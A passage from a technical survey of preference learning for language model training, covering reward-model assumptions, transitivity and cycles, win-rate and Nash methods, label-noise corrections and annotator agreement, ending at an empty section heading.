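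The model also covers judges who only add up rewards, because *V* can be zero everywhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score in a logistic model of choice. A chess player may like capturing the opponent's queen only because it helps win the game. A learner that treats the capture as a reward in itself would learn the wrong goal.

*SP3O* (2026) similarly objects that regret requires the judge to understand how the whole environment behaves. Its model lies between summed reward and regret and includes an estimate of future reward.

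Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the learner's model. Showing participants the calculated regret or summed reward of each clip brought their answers close to the intended model, as did training them to use that model. Showing these values is impractical because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired participants. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings.

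### Eliciting sizes directly

In language model training, the sizes of reward differences matter even without chance events, because a change that improves responses to one prompt may worsen responses to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

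There is a proof that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model if it learns only which of two responses is better. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error, while another makes small improvements to the responses to two other prompts. The second model would win two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction matters far more.

The proof assumes that labels are error-free, so it does not rule out learning the sizes of preferences from error rates. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice. People might choose the better response nearly 100% of the time both when it corrects an obvious spelling mistake and when it corrects dangerous medical advice. A Bradley–Terry model would then give the two corrections equal importance. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which cannot show how often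 people would disagree.

Their alternative is to ask labellers how much money they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses, and labellers reported that each answer took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained with DPO on plain comparisons. The test favours the new method because it measures success by the same kind of answer used in training, but it shows that training on plain comparisons did not recover the stated amounts well. No money changed hands, so the amounts may differ from what people would really pay.

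*ResponseRank* ranks the comparisons themselves by strength instead of using prices. In the opening example, learning that the preference for *B* over *C* is stronger than the preference for *A* over *B* would be enough to show that the reward of *B* is above 0.5. Always producing *B* is then the better policy.

Another option is to have people compare lotteries, on a scale where *A* is worth 1 and *C* is worth 0. A judge values *B* at *p* if they are indifferent between getting *B* for certain and a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. A researcher could start with *p* = 0.5. If the judge prefers *B*, its value lies between 0.5 and 1, and the next question could use *p* = 0.75. Five error-free answers narrow the value to an interval of width 1/32. Skalse and colleagues prove that any ambiguity left by lottery comparisons does not affect the optimal policy in the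 same environment.

However, the judge must understand the probabilities and rank gambles by expected reward. Marklund and Van Roy think lotteries over endless trajectories are too much for a person to process. Lotteries over short outcomes are more manageable. For instance, a labeller could choose between a medical assistant that always gives an adequate answer and one that gives an excellent answer 99% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time.

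## Transitivity and the independence of other options

Summed reward, regret and bootstrapped return each assign a number to a clip, and the learner assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between two clips' numbers. Comparisons can contradict this assumption. If people usually prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, a reward model with one number per option predicts that they will usually prefer *a* to *c*. The Plackett–Luce model also predicts that the odds of choosing *a* over *b* are the same whether or not *c* is available.

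### Three degrees of transitivity

One inconsistent answer does not refute transitivity, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Psychologists and economists therefore define it for probabilities. Suppose that P(*a* ≻ *b*) and P(*b* ≻ *c*) are both at least 1/2. The three usual versions are:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(*a* ≻ *c*) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(*a* ≻ *c*) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
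- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(*a* ≻ *c*) is at least the larger of the other two.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three because its odds multiply along a chain, and the product of two numbers that are each at least 1 is at least as large as either number. This product rule is stricter than strong transitivity because it gives P(*a* ≻ *c*) an exact value, not just a minimum.

Thurstone's general law, which lets some options have noisier impressions than others, guarantees only the moderate version. Suppose *c* is a long technical answer that readers find hard to assess, and the impressions of *a*, *b* and *c* have centres of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then *a* beats *b* 92% of the time and *b* beats *c* 63% of the time, but *a* beats *c* only 74% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because the noise in *c* affects the third comparison but not the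 first. Moderate transitivity always holds, because the standard deviation of the difference between *a* and *c* is at most the sum of the standard deviations of the differences for the other two pairs.

### Mixtures of rankings

A judge's answers may also come from several different rankings. Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that if each answer comes from some probability distribution over rankings, whatever its form, then

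P(*a* ≻ *c*) ≥ P(*a* ≻ *b*) + P(*b* ≻ *c*) − 1

The inequality holds because every ranking with *a* before *b* and *b* before *c* also has *a* before *c*. The rankings that lack the first preference have a total probability of 1 − P(*a* ≻ *b*), and those that lack the second have 1 − P(*b* ≻ *c*). All the others put *a* before *c*, and their total probability is at least 1 minus both amounts, which equals the right-hand side.

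This condition allows some cycles. Suppose the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* each have a probability of 1/3:

| Ranking | *a* before *b* | *b* before *c* | *c* before *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *bca* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *cab* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is transitive, and even weak stochastic transitivity then fails. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people. One person can produce the same pattern. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student's advisor who, given two meeting places, always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over many weeks,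 she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

A ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. A cycle of 2/3 majorities reaches this limit. A cycle of 70% majorities would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. This limit applies only if the same mixture of rankings is used for every pair. If different groups judged different pairs, the combined data could contain a stronger cycle.

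The following table shows what each condition implies for P(*a* ≻ *c*):

| Condition | *a* over *b* 60%, *b* over *c* 70% | Both 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of rankings | At least 30% | At least 80% |
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| Strong transitivity | At least 70% | At least 90% |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.8% | 98.8% |

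Neither weak transitivity nor the mixture condition implies the other. The advisor's choices satisfy the mixture condition but not weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second advisor, whose rates are 90%, 90% and 70%. He satisfies weak transitivity, but no set of teaching locations could explain his choices, because the two 90% rates would then require him to prefer *a* to *c* at least 80% of the time.

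For up to five options, the inequality is also sufficient. If it holds for every set of three options, some distribution over rankings produces exactly those pairwise probabilities. With six or more options, further conditions must also hold.

Correct probabilities would satisfy the theorem's inequality, but RPC's separately trained classifiers can violate it. Hüllermeier and colleagues concede that independent training is therefore not entirely justified, though in their experience violations were not very common. They suggest adjusting the predictions to satisfy the inequality.

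### Fitting utilities to a cycle

Suppose a dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair in the cycle of 2/3 majorities. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have the same number of wins. A Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood reproduces these totals, so it assigns all three options the same utility. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the correct rates. A reward model would learn the same utilities from a judge who chose at random every time.

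If judges compare some pairs more often than others, the model can produce an order that reflects only how the researchers collected the data. With three times as many comparisons of *a* and *b* as of each of the other pairs, the model ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* third. It then predicts that judges prefer *a* to *c* 55% of the time, when they do so 33% of the time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, a cycle of majority preferences. "Represent" here can only mean matching which response the majority prefers, because matching the percentages as well would require the product rule. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows.

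That theorem does not measure how common cycles are. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so there would be about 16 cycles even if only one set in 10,000 formed one. A cycle among poor responses would do little harm to a policy that rarely produces those responses.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) applies to choices from larger sets and requires the odds between two options to stay the same when another option is added. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a car or a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the odds of car against red bus must stay at 1. The odds of red bus against blue bus are also 1, because the commuter has no reason to prefer either, so each option has a probability of 1/3 and the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The commuter would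 probably still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1 to 2.

The commuter's utilities for the two buses are correlated, but the Plackett–Luce model assumes independent errors. Yellott argued for Gumbel errors by copying every option equally often, which leaves the shares unchanged. If only one option is copied, as with the buses, the model predicts the wrong shares.

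Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal this failure. The commuter chooses the car over either bus half the time and has no preference between the buses, so all three pairwise rates are 50%. A Bradley–Terry model with equal weights fits them perfectly. Only choices among all three options, or rankings of them, can show that the Plackett–Luce model is wrong.

Pairwise data can still refute IIA in other cases, but can never establish it. If IIA holds, the odds between two options are the same in a choice among three as in a separate comparison, so the odds of *a* over *c* must equal the odds of *a* over *b* times the odds of *b* over *c*. In the cycle of 2/3 majorities, the odds of *a* over *b* and of *b* over *c* are both 2, so the odds of *a* over *c* should be 4, but they are 1/2.

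Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose *a* is a short answer, and *b* and *b*′ are two versions of a long one. Half the labellers rank *a* first, half rank it last, and all of them order the long versions at random. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings gives *a* a weight of 0.78 and each long version a weight of 1, which implies that *a* beats *b* only 44% of the time. Fitting it to all the pairs in the rankings gives equal weights and the correct rate of 50%. The whole-ranking loss uses data more efficiently when they follow the Plackett–Luce model, but here it gives the wrong pairwise rates however much data there is.

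### Experiments with people

A simple rule can make one person's preferences cyclic. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who chooses the more intelligent of two applicants if their test scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose the applicants are as follows:

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
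| *x* | 121 | 6 |
| *y* | 123 | 4 |
| *z* | 125 | 2 |

The employer prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* for their experience, but *z* to *x* for intelligence. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, is reasonable if small differences in test scores are unreliable. Someone comparing language model responses could also ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the clearer response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise says that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

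Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by $0.25, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences easy to ignore.

He first tested 18 students and selected the eight who tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last. These eight then compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One chose each gamble over the next in 75% to 85% of comparisons, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Another explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.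 The students were still almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky concluded that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that his test used the wrong statistical distribution, and with a corrected test they found only one significant violation. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used a more accurate method and found three.

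Regenwetter and colleagues had a more basic objection. A violation of weak transitivity does not show that anyone ever held a cyclic preference, since the advisor in their example violates it too. They tested the condition for mixtures of rankings instead, which they write as the triangle inequality

P(*a* ≻ *b*) + P(*b* ≻ *c*) − P(*a* ≻ *c*) ≤ 1

Six of Tversky's eight students had choice rates that violated at least one of the 20 inequalities, but the violations were statistically significant for only one student. The student with the 15% rate violated 6 of the 20, but by such small amounts that the *p*-value was 0.34.

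The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for intransitivity. Each student judged three sets of gambles, and only two of the 54 sets of results showed a significant violation, both from the same student. In simulations with randomly chosen violations of the model, the test detected 77% of them. This figure is an average, so the test may be less sensitive to the pattern that a lexicographic semiorder produces.

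Regenwetter and colleagues' results also show why counting cycles is misleading. They grouped each student's first answers to all the pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted the cyclic triples in each group. For one student, 49 of the 200 triples were cyclic, and tossing a coin for every answer would produce about 50. Yet the student's overall choice rates fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly. Forced choices between options that a person considers equal can therefore create many cycles, even if the person has no cyclic preference.

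Later studies disagree about how much intransitivity remains. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with two models that allow cycles. One was a version of the threshold rule. In the other, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can also produce cycles if large differences count disproportionately. Suppose an advantage of *n* steps counts as *n* for the prize but 0.4*n*² for the chance. The prize then decides between gambles one or two steps apart, and the chance decides when they are three or more steps apart. One of the models that predict violations of weak transitivity fitted both well and best for two thirds of the participants for whom the researchers could make predictions.

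Earlier Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of participants across the replications. A significance test rejects transitivity only if the data would be very unlikely under it, while a Bayesian analysis compares how well two models predict the data. The same 20 answers per pair can therefore count against transitivity in one analysis but be consistent with it in the other.

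*Risky decision making* cites several attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern, while Ranyard and colleagues cite a largely different group of studies that did. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that the method of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, but the answers are not independent if a mood lasts for several choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choice rates to separate preferences from noise, and concluded that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity in two datasets were genuine.

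Some people therefore probably have cyclic preferences, at least among gambles designed to produce cycles. These experiments do not show how common cycles are when people compare texts.

### Language models as judges

Many evaluations of language models use another language model as the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on outputs from sets of three models. Its judgements were non-transitive in all four scenarios, generally more so when the models being compared were closer in performance. The judgements of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo were more non-transitive, and about equally so in each scenario. The researchers suggest that it could not distinguish the outputs by quality, so its biases largely determined its choices.

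These cycles could mostly reflect a weak judge, in which case a better judge would produce fewer. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates on these models and achieved only limited improvements. *ELSPR* instead looks for non-transitive preferences in the data used to train judge models and removes them.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise alone could explain inconsistencies in language models' own preferences. One dataset came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. For every combination of model and dataset, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were significantly larger than a single ordering plus random noise would produce.

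Choices can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, as when *a* beats *b* 60% of the time, *b* beats *c* 70% and *a* beats *c* 65%. Random utility models are certain to satisfy strong transitivity only if their errors are independent and identically distributed, although the paper states that all of them do. In the earlier example, the advisor's utility for each meeting place varies from day to day, and her choices violate even weak transitivity. The result is therefore evidence against a single ordering with simple noise, but not against a mixture of orderings, which was a better predictor in the paper.

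None of these studies measures human preferences. They matter for training when a language model supplies the comparisons, because training a reward model on those comparisons assumes a consistency that the judge lacks.

### Maximising a win rate

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the idea that a single reward determines human preferences a strong assumption. Several methods avoid this assumption by working with the probabilities that one response beats another. Azar and colleagues proposed one of the first, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in 2023.

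IPO also addresses a problem with DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit as the preference rate approaches 100%. If one response in a pair wins every recorded comparison, DPO can always reduce its loss by making the losing response less probable, whatever the value of β. Such one-sided records are common because many pairs are compared only once.

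IPO uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The policy π maximises the average of

P(*y* ≻ *y*′) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where *y* comes from π and *y*′ comes from a fixed comparison policy μ. With *h*(*y*) = β ln(π/π₀), as in DPO, the loss for one comparison is proportional to

(*h*(*y*_w) − *h*(*y*_l) − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest when the two values of *h* differ by 1/2, and widening the gap further raises the loss. If β = 0.1 and the preferred response always wins, the ratio of its probability to the rejected response's grows to e⁵, or about 148, times its value under π₀. If the preferred response wins only two thirds of the time, the best gap is 1/6 and the ratio grows about fivefold.

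The first term of the objective is a response's average win rate against μ. This is like a Borda score that gives more weight to frequent opponents, so the ranking of responses depends on μ. In the cycle of 2/3 majorities, all three responses have the same win rate if μ produces them equally often. If μ produces *a* 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the win rates of *a*, *b* and *c* are 50%, 43% and 57%. Training favours *c* because it beats *a*, the most common response. IPO cannot represent a cycle because it gives each response one score, even though it does not assume that a utility explains the comparisons.

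### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats training as a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes two stages. The first uses maximum likelihood to fit a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one a judge would prefer. The second looks for a Nash equilibrium of the game. Without a KL penalty, an equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

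Suppose judges prefer *a* to *b* 60% of the time, *b* to *c* 60% and *c* to *a* 70%. With equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry model ranks *c* first because it has the most wins. The equilibrium policy produces *a* 25% of the time, *b* 50% and *c* 25%. The table shows how often each policy wins against a policy that always gives the same response, counting identical responses as half a win.

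| Policy | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Always *b* | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Always *c* | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response *b* has the highest probability because the margin between *c* and *a* is the widest. Near-duplicates do not distort the result. If *c* came in two equivalent versions, they would share its 25%.

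This guarantee has drawbacks. The policy has to vary its answer to the same prompt, and a quarter of the time it gives *a*, although 70% of judges prefer *c* to *a*. The objective also ignores how much better the winning answer is. In the earlier example, where 51% of rankings are *abc* and 49% are *bca*, the equilibrium policy always gives *a*, which nearly half the rankings place last.

The equilibrium is also harder to find than the maximum of a fixed reward. If each policy learned the best reply to the other, training could cycle indefinitely from *a* to *c* to *b* and back to *a*. A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and suitable algorithms can then converge to it, but the resulting policy compromises between winning and staying close to π₀.

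### Preference models that allow cycles

A preference model that reads both responses together can represent any cycle, as the separate classifiers in RPC can. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that early models of this kind need a great deal of computation to rank many responses, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

A model can avoid most of this cost by computing a short vector for each response once and then comparing the vectors with a simple formula. For example, each response *i* could have two numbers, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ, with

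ln odds(*i* over *j*) = *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ

Swapping the responses changes the sign, as it should. If the vectors of *a*, *b* and *c* have equal lengths and point 120° apart, the formula produces a cycle with three equal majorities.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* divides preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, the log odds in the game above are 0.405 for *a* over *b*, 0.405 for *b* over *c* and 0.847 for *c* over *a*. Their average, 0.553, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it leaves −0.147, −0.147 and 0.295, which add up to 0 apart from rounding and so correspond to utilities of −0.147, 0 and 0.147 for *a*, *b* and *c*. The cyclic part here is larger than any difference in utility. For the cycle of 2/3 majorities, the utilities are all zero and only the cyclic part remains.

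When the cyclic part of the preferences is small, a reward model loses little accuracy by ignoring it and has far fewer quantities to estimate. For 100 responses to one prompt, a reward model has 99 free utility differences, while a model of unrestricted pairwise preferences has 4,950 separate probabilities. With few comparisons per pair, the more flexible model can fit random errors as if they were cycles.

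## Errors in human comparisons

Random errors can make a strong preference look weak. To separate errors from preferences, a learner needs assumptions about how people err. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model in the usual way relies on four:

- Errors are independent. Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, and errors cancel over many answers only if they have no common cause.
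- Errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows. The learner needs this to convert a preference rate into a difference in utility.
- All judges have the same error rate in every context. The learner can then put answers from different people and prompts on one scale.
- Whether a comparison enters the data does not depend on the answer. Otherwise the recorded answers differ systematically from the ones people would give.

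### Random flips

Under logistic noise, people almost never choose the worse option when the difference is large enough. Christiano and colleagues added their 10% chance of a random answer because people keep making some errors however large the difference is. A similar model has a constant flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded answer is the opposite of the intended one. For example, a person might misread which response is which. If people prefer *a* to *b* with probability *p*, the recorded rate is

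*q* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

With a true preference rate of 90% and 10% random flips, *q* is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the flips then estimates log-odds of 1.52 instead of 2.20. The same flip rate affects other preferences as follows:

| True rate | Recorded rate | True log-odds | Estimated log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
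| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Flipped labels shrink the estimated reward difference by a fifth for the 60% preference and by more than half for the 99% preference. This changes the relative sizes of the differences, so rescaling the rewards cannot correct it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A learner that knows ε can solve the equation for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 10% of answers are flipped at random and one option is recorded as preferred in 82% of comparisons, the estimated true rate is (0.82 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.72/0.80, or 90%. This correction makes the estimate less precise. At a true rate of 90%, the learner needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision with 10% flips as without any, and about 68 times as many with 40% flips. With 50% flips, the answers carry no information about which option is preferred.

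With only one answer for most pairs, the correction has to apply to the loss for a single comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used by robust DPO (rDPO):

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded answer) − ε × loss(opposite answer)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the better response scores 0.8 higher than the other. The ordinary loss is then 0.371 if the label is correct and 1.171 if it is flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), the corrected loss is 0.271 for a correct label and 1.271 for a flipped one. The average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.271 + 0.1 × 1.271 = 0.371, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

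Conservative DPO (cDPO) instead averages the two ordinary losses with weights 1 − ε and ε. This stops reward differences from growing without limit but does not correct for the flipped labels. When the true rate is 90% and the recorded rate is 82%, the average loss is lowest at a predicted rate of 75.6%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 82%.

### When the flip rate is unknown

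If 82% of recorded answers favour *a*, the share of intended answers favouring *a* could be 82% with no errors, 90% with 10% of answers flipped, or 100% with 18% flipped. Collecting more answers about the same pair cannot distinguish these cases.

Answers about other pairs can help detect flips if the intended answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, true rates of 90% for *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* imply 98.8% for *a* over *c*. With 10% flips, the recorded rates are 82%, 82% and 89%. A Bradley–Terry model without flips would predict 95% for the last pair from the two 82% rates. The lower recorded rate is evidence of flips, but it could also mean that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Researchers can instead insert questions with obvious answers and count the mistakes, but people may make mistakes at a different rate on harder questions.

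Identifying which individual answers are flipped is harder still. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit for data with one answer per pair. If an answer is as likely to be flipped as not, even a learner that knows the true reward difference *d* will misjudge whether it is flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|*d*|). This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 10% for a difference of 2.2. Finding every flip among *n* comparisons requires differences of order ln *n*. For 20,000 comparisons this is about 9.9, which corresponds to a preference rate of 99.995%.

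Some losses work without an estimate of the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which loss(Δ) + loss(−Δ) is a constant *K*, where Δ is the lead of the recorded winner. One example is 1/(1 + e^Δ). Flips change the expected loss to

(1 − ε) loss(Δ) + ε loss(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) loss(Δ) + ε*K*

With the example loss, the reward function with the lowest expected loss is the same with or without flips, as long as the flip rate is below 50%. For a single pair, however, the loss keeps falling as the reward for the majority's choice rises further above the other, whether the majority is 60% or 99%. The loss therefore preserves the order of the options but not the sizes of the differences between them.

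### Careful and careless judges

A model with one error rate gives careful and careless judges equal influence. Suppose one judge chooses the better response 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and they disagree about a pair. If neither response was more likely to be better beforehand, the first judge is right with probability

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

A model that treats the judges alike would put this at 50%.

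A learner can estimate reliability without knowing the correct answers if at least three judges compare the same pairs. When errors are independent and two judges are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Suppose three judges are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. A researcher who knows only these agreement rates can calculate how reliable each judge is, provided that every judge does better than chance. But judges who share a bias also agree often, so this method would overrate them.

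Crowd-BT (2013) gives each annotator a single weight for reliability, but reliability can also vary with the question. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a probability that a label is flipped, which depends on the instance. Luo and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates converge to the truth only if this model of the flips is correct.

### Errors that repeat

Even a small correlation between errors greatly reduces the benefit of extra answers. If the errors in any two answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 answers are about as informative as 9 independent ones, and no number of answers is more informative than 10 independent ones.

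*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by two numbers that separate random errors from repeatable ones. The first, β, multiplies the difference between the judge's own scores in the logistic formula, so a high β means consistent answers. The second, λ, measures how well the judge knows the true reward. The judge's scores use weights drawn once from a normal distribution around the true weights, with a standard deviation of 1/λ. A judge with a high β and a low λ gives the same wrong answer about some pairs each time the question is repeated. Asking other judges helps only if they have different misconceptions. In this work, an algorithm that knew the judge's competence found substantially better policies, but in practice the competence is also unknown.

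The following table compares the error models by how often a judge chooses the worse option:

| Error model | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 2 | Difference of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise | 38% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 10% flips, no other noise | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Logistic noise and 10% flips | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| Careful judge, β = 2 | 27% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| Careless judge, β = 0.5 | 44% | 27% | 8% |
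| Judge who always overrates the worse option by 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With many independent answers, the majority is correct in every row but the last, where it is wrong whenever the true difference is below 1.

There is some evidence that people's errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which people rated single prompts or responses. In one, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Such inconsistency could average out over many annotators. But in the other dataset, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

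The scale may explain part of this difference, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also ratings, and the difference may not appear in comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Which comparisons enter the data

Christiano and colleagues used earlier answers to choose which clips to show next. Choosing clips this way does not by itself bias maximum likelihood estimation if the error model is correct, because the probability of an answer depends only on the clips, not on why the algorithm chose them. If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs affects the result, as in the cycle where extra comparisons of one pair changed the fitted order.

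Keeping or discarding comparisons based on their answers causes bias even when the model is correct. Suppose 70% of people prefer *a* to *b*, three annotators judge each such pair, and the researchers keep only unanimous results. All three choose *a* with probability 0.343 and *b* with probability 0.027, so 93% of the remaining pairs favour *a*. The estimated log-odds are then three times the true value, 2.54 instead of 0.85. Filtering by agreement removes many errors, but it also makes weak preferences look stronger than they are.

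### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators is the usual measure of data quality. Some studies report the percentage of pairs on which two people chose the same response. Others use Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common answers, 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6. When answers also record the strength of a preference, researchers often use a weighted κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

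According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), earlier studies found agreement of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music, though these percentages are not directly comparable across studies. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 randomly selected samples. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on the same task, but this could partly reflect shared errors.

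Filtering has a large effect on published agreement figures. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reported agreement on helpfulness ratings before and after quality control, which included keeping only the three annotators who agreed most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected a larger dataset from more than 6,400 annotators, also kept the three closest answers for each pair, and discarded the pair if those three still differed widely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual answers behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including answers that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

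| Data | Size | Annotators per item | Filtering by agreement | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 4 | No | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | About 12,000 pairs | 3–5 | No | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, initial helpfulness ratings | Final set has 21,362 responses | Up to 5 | No | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, final helpfulness ratings | 21,362 responses | 3 kept | Yes | 0.706 |
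| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 kept of 3–5 | Yes | 0.890 |

Wang and colleagues attribute their high figure to filtering and to strict recruitment and quality control. The figure covers only the answers they kept, so it does not measure how often two new annotators would agree.

Low agreement does not have to mean many errors. Zhang and colleagues found that matters such as length, style and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they analysed, and people can reasonably differ about these. Asking the same person twice removes differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and flipped answers independently at a rate ε, the agreement would be

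(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.68

which gives a flip rate of 20%. That is the top of the range of 5–20% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers typical. The calculation misses repeatable errors, because they count as agreement, and participants may have remembered some of their answers.

Participants repeated 17 of the 29 choices they had called slight preferences (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). Logistic noise would produce a difference in this direction, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

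### Simulated teachers with different faults

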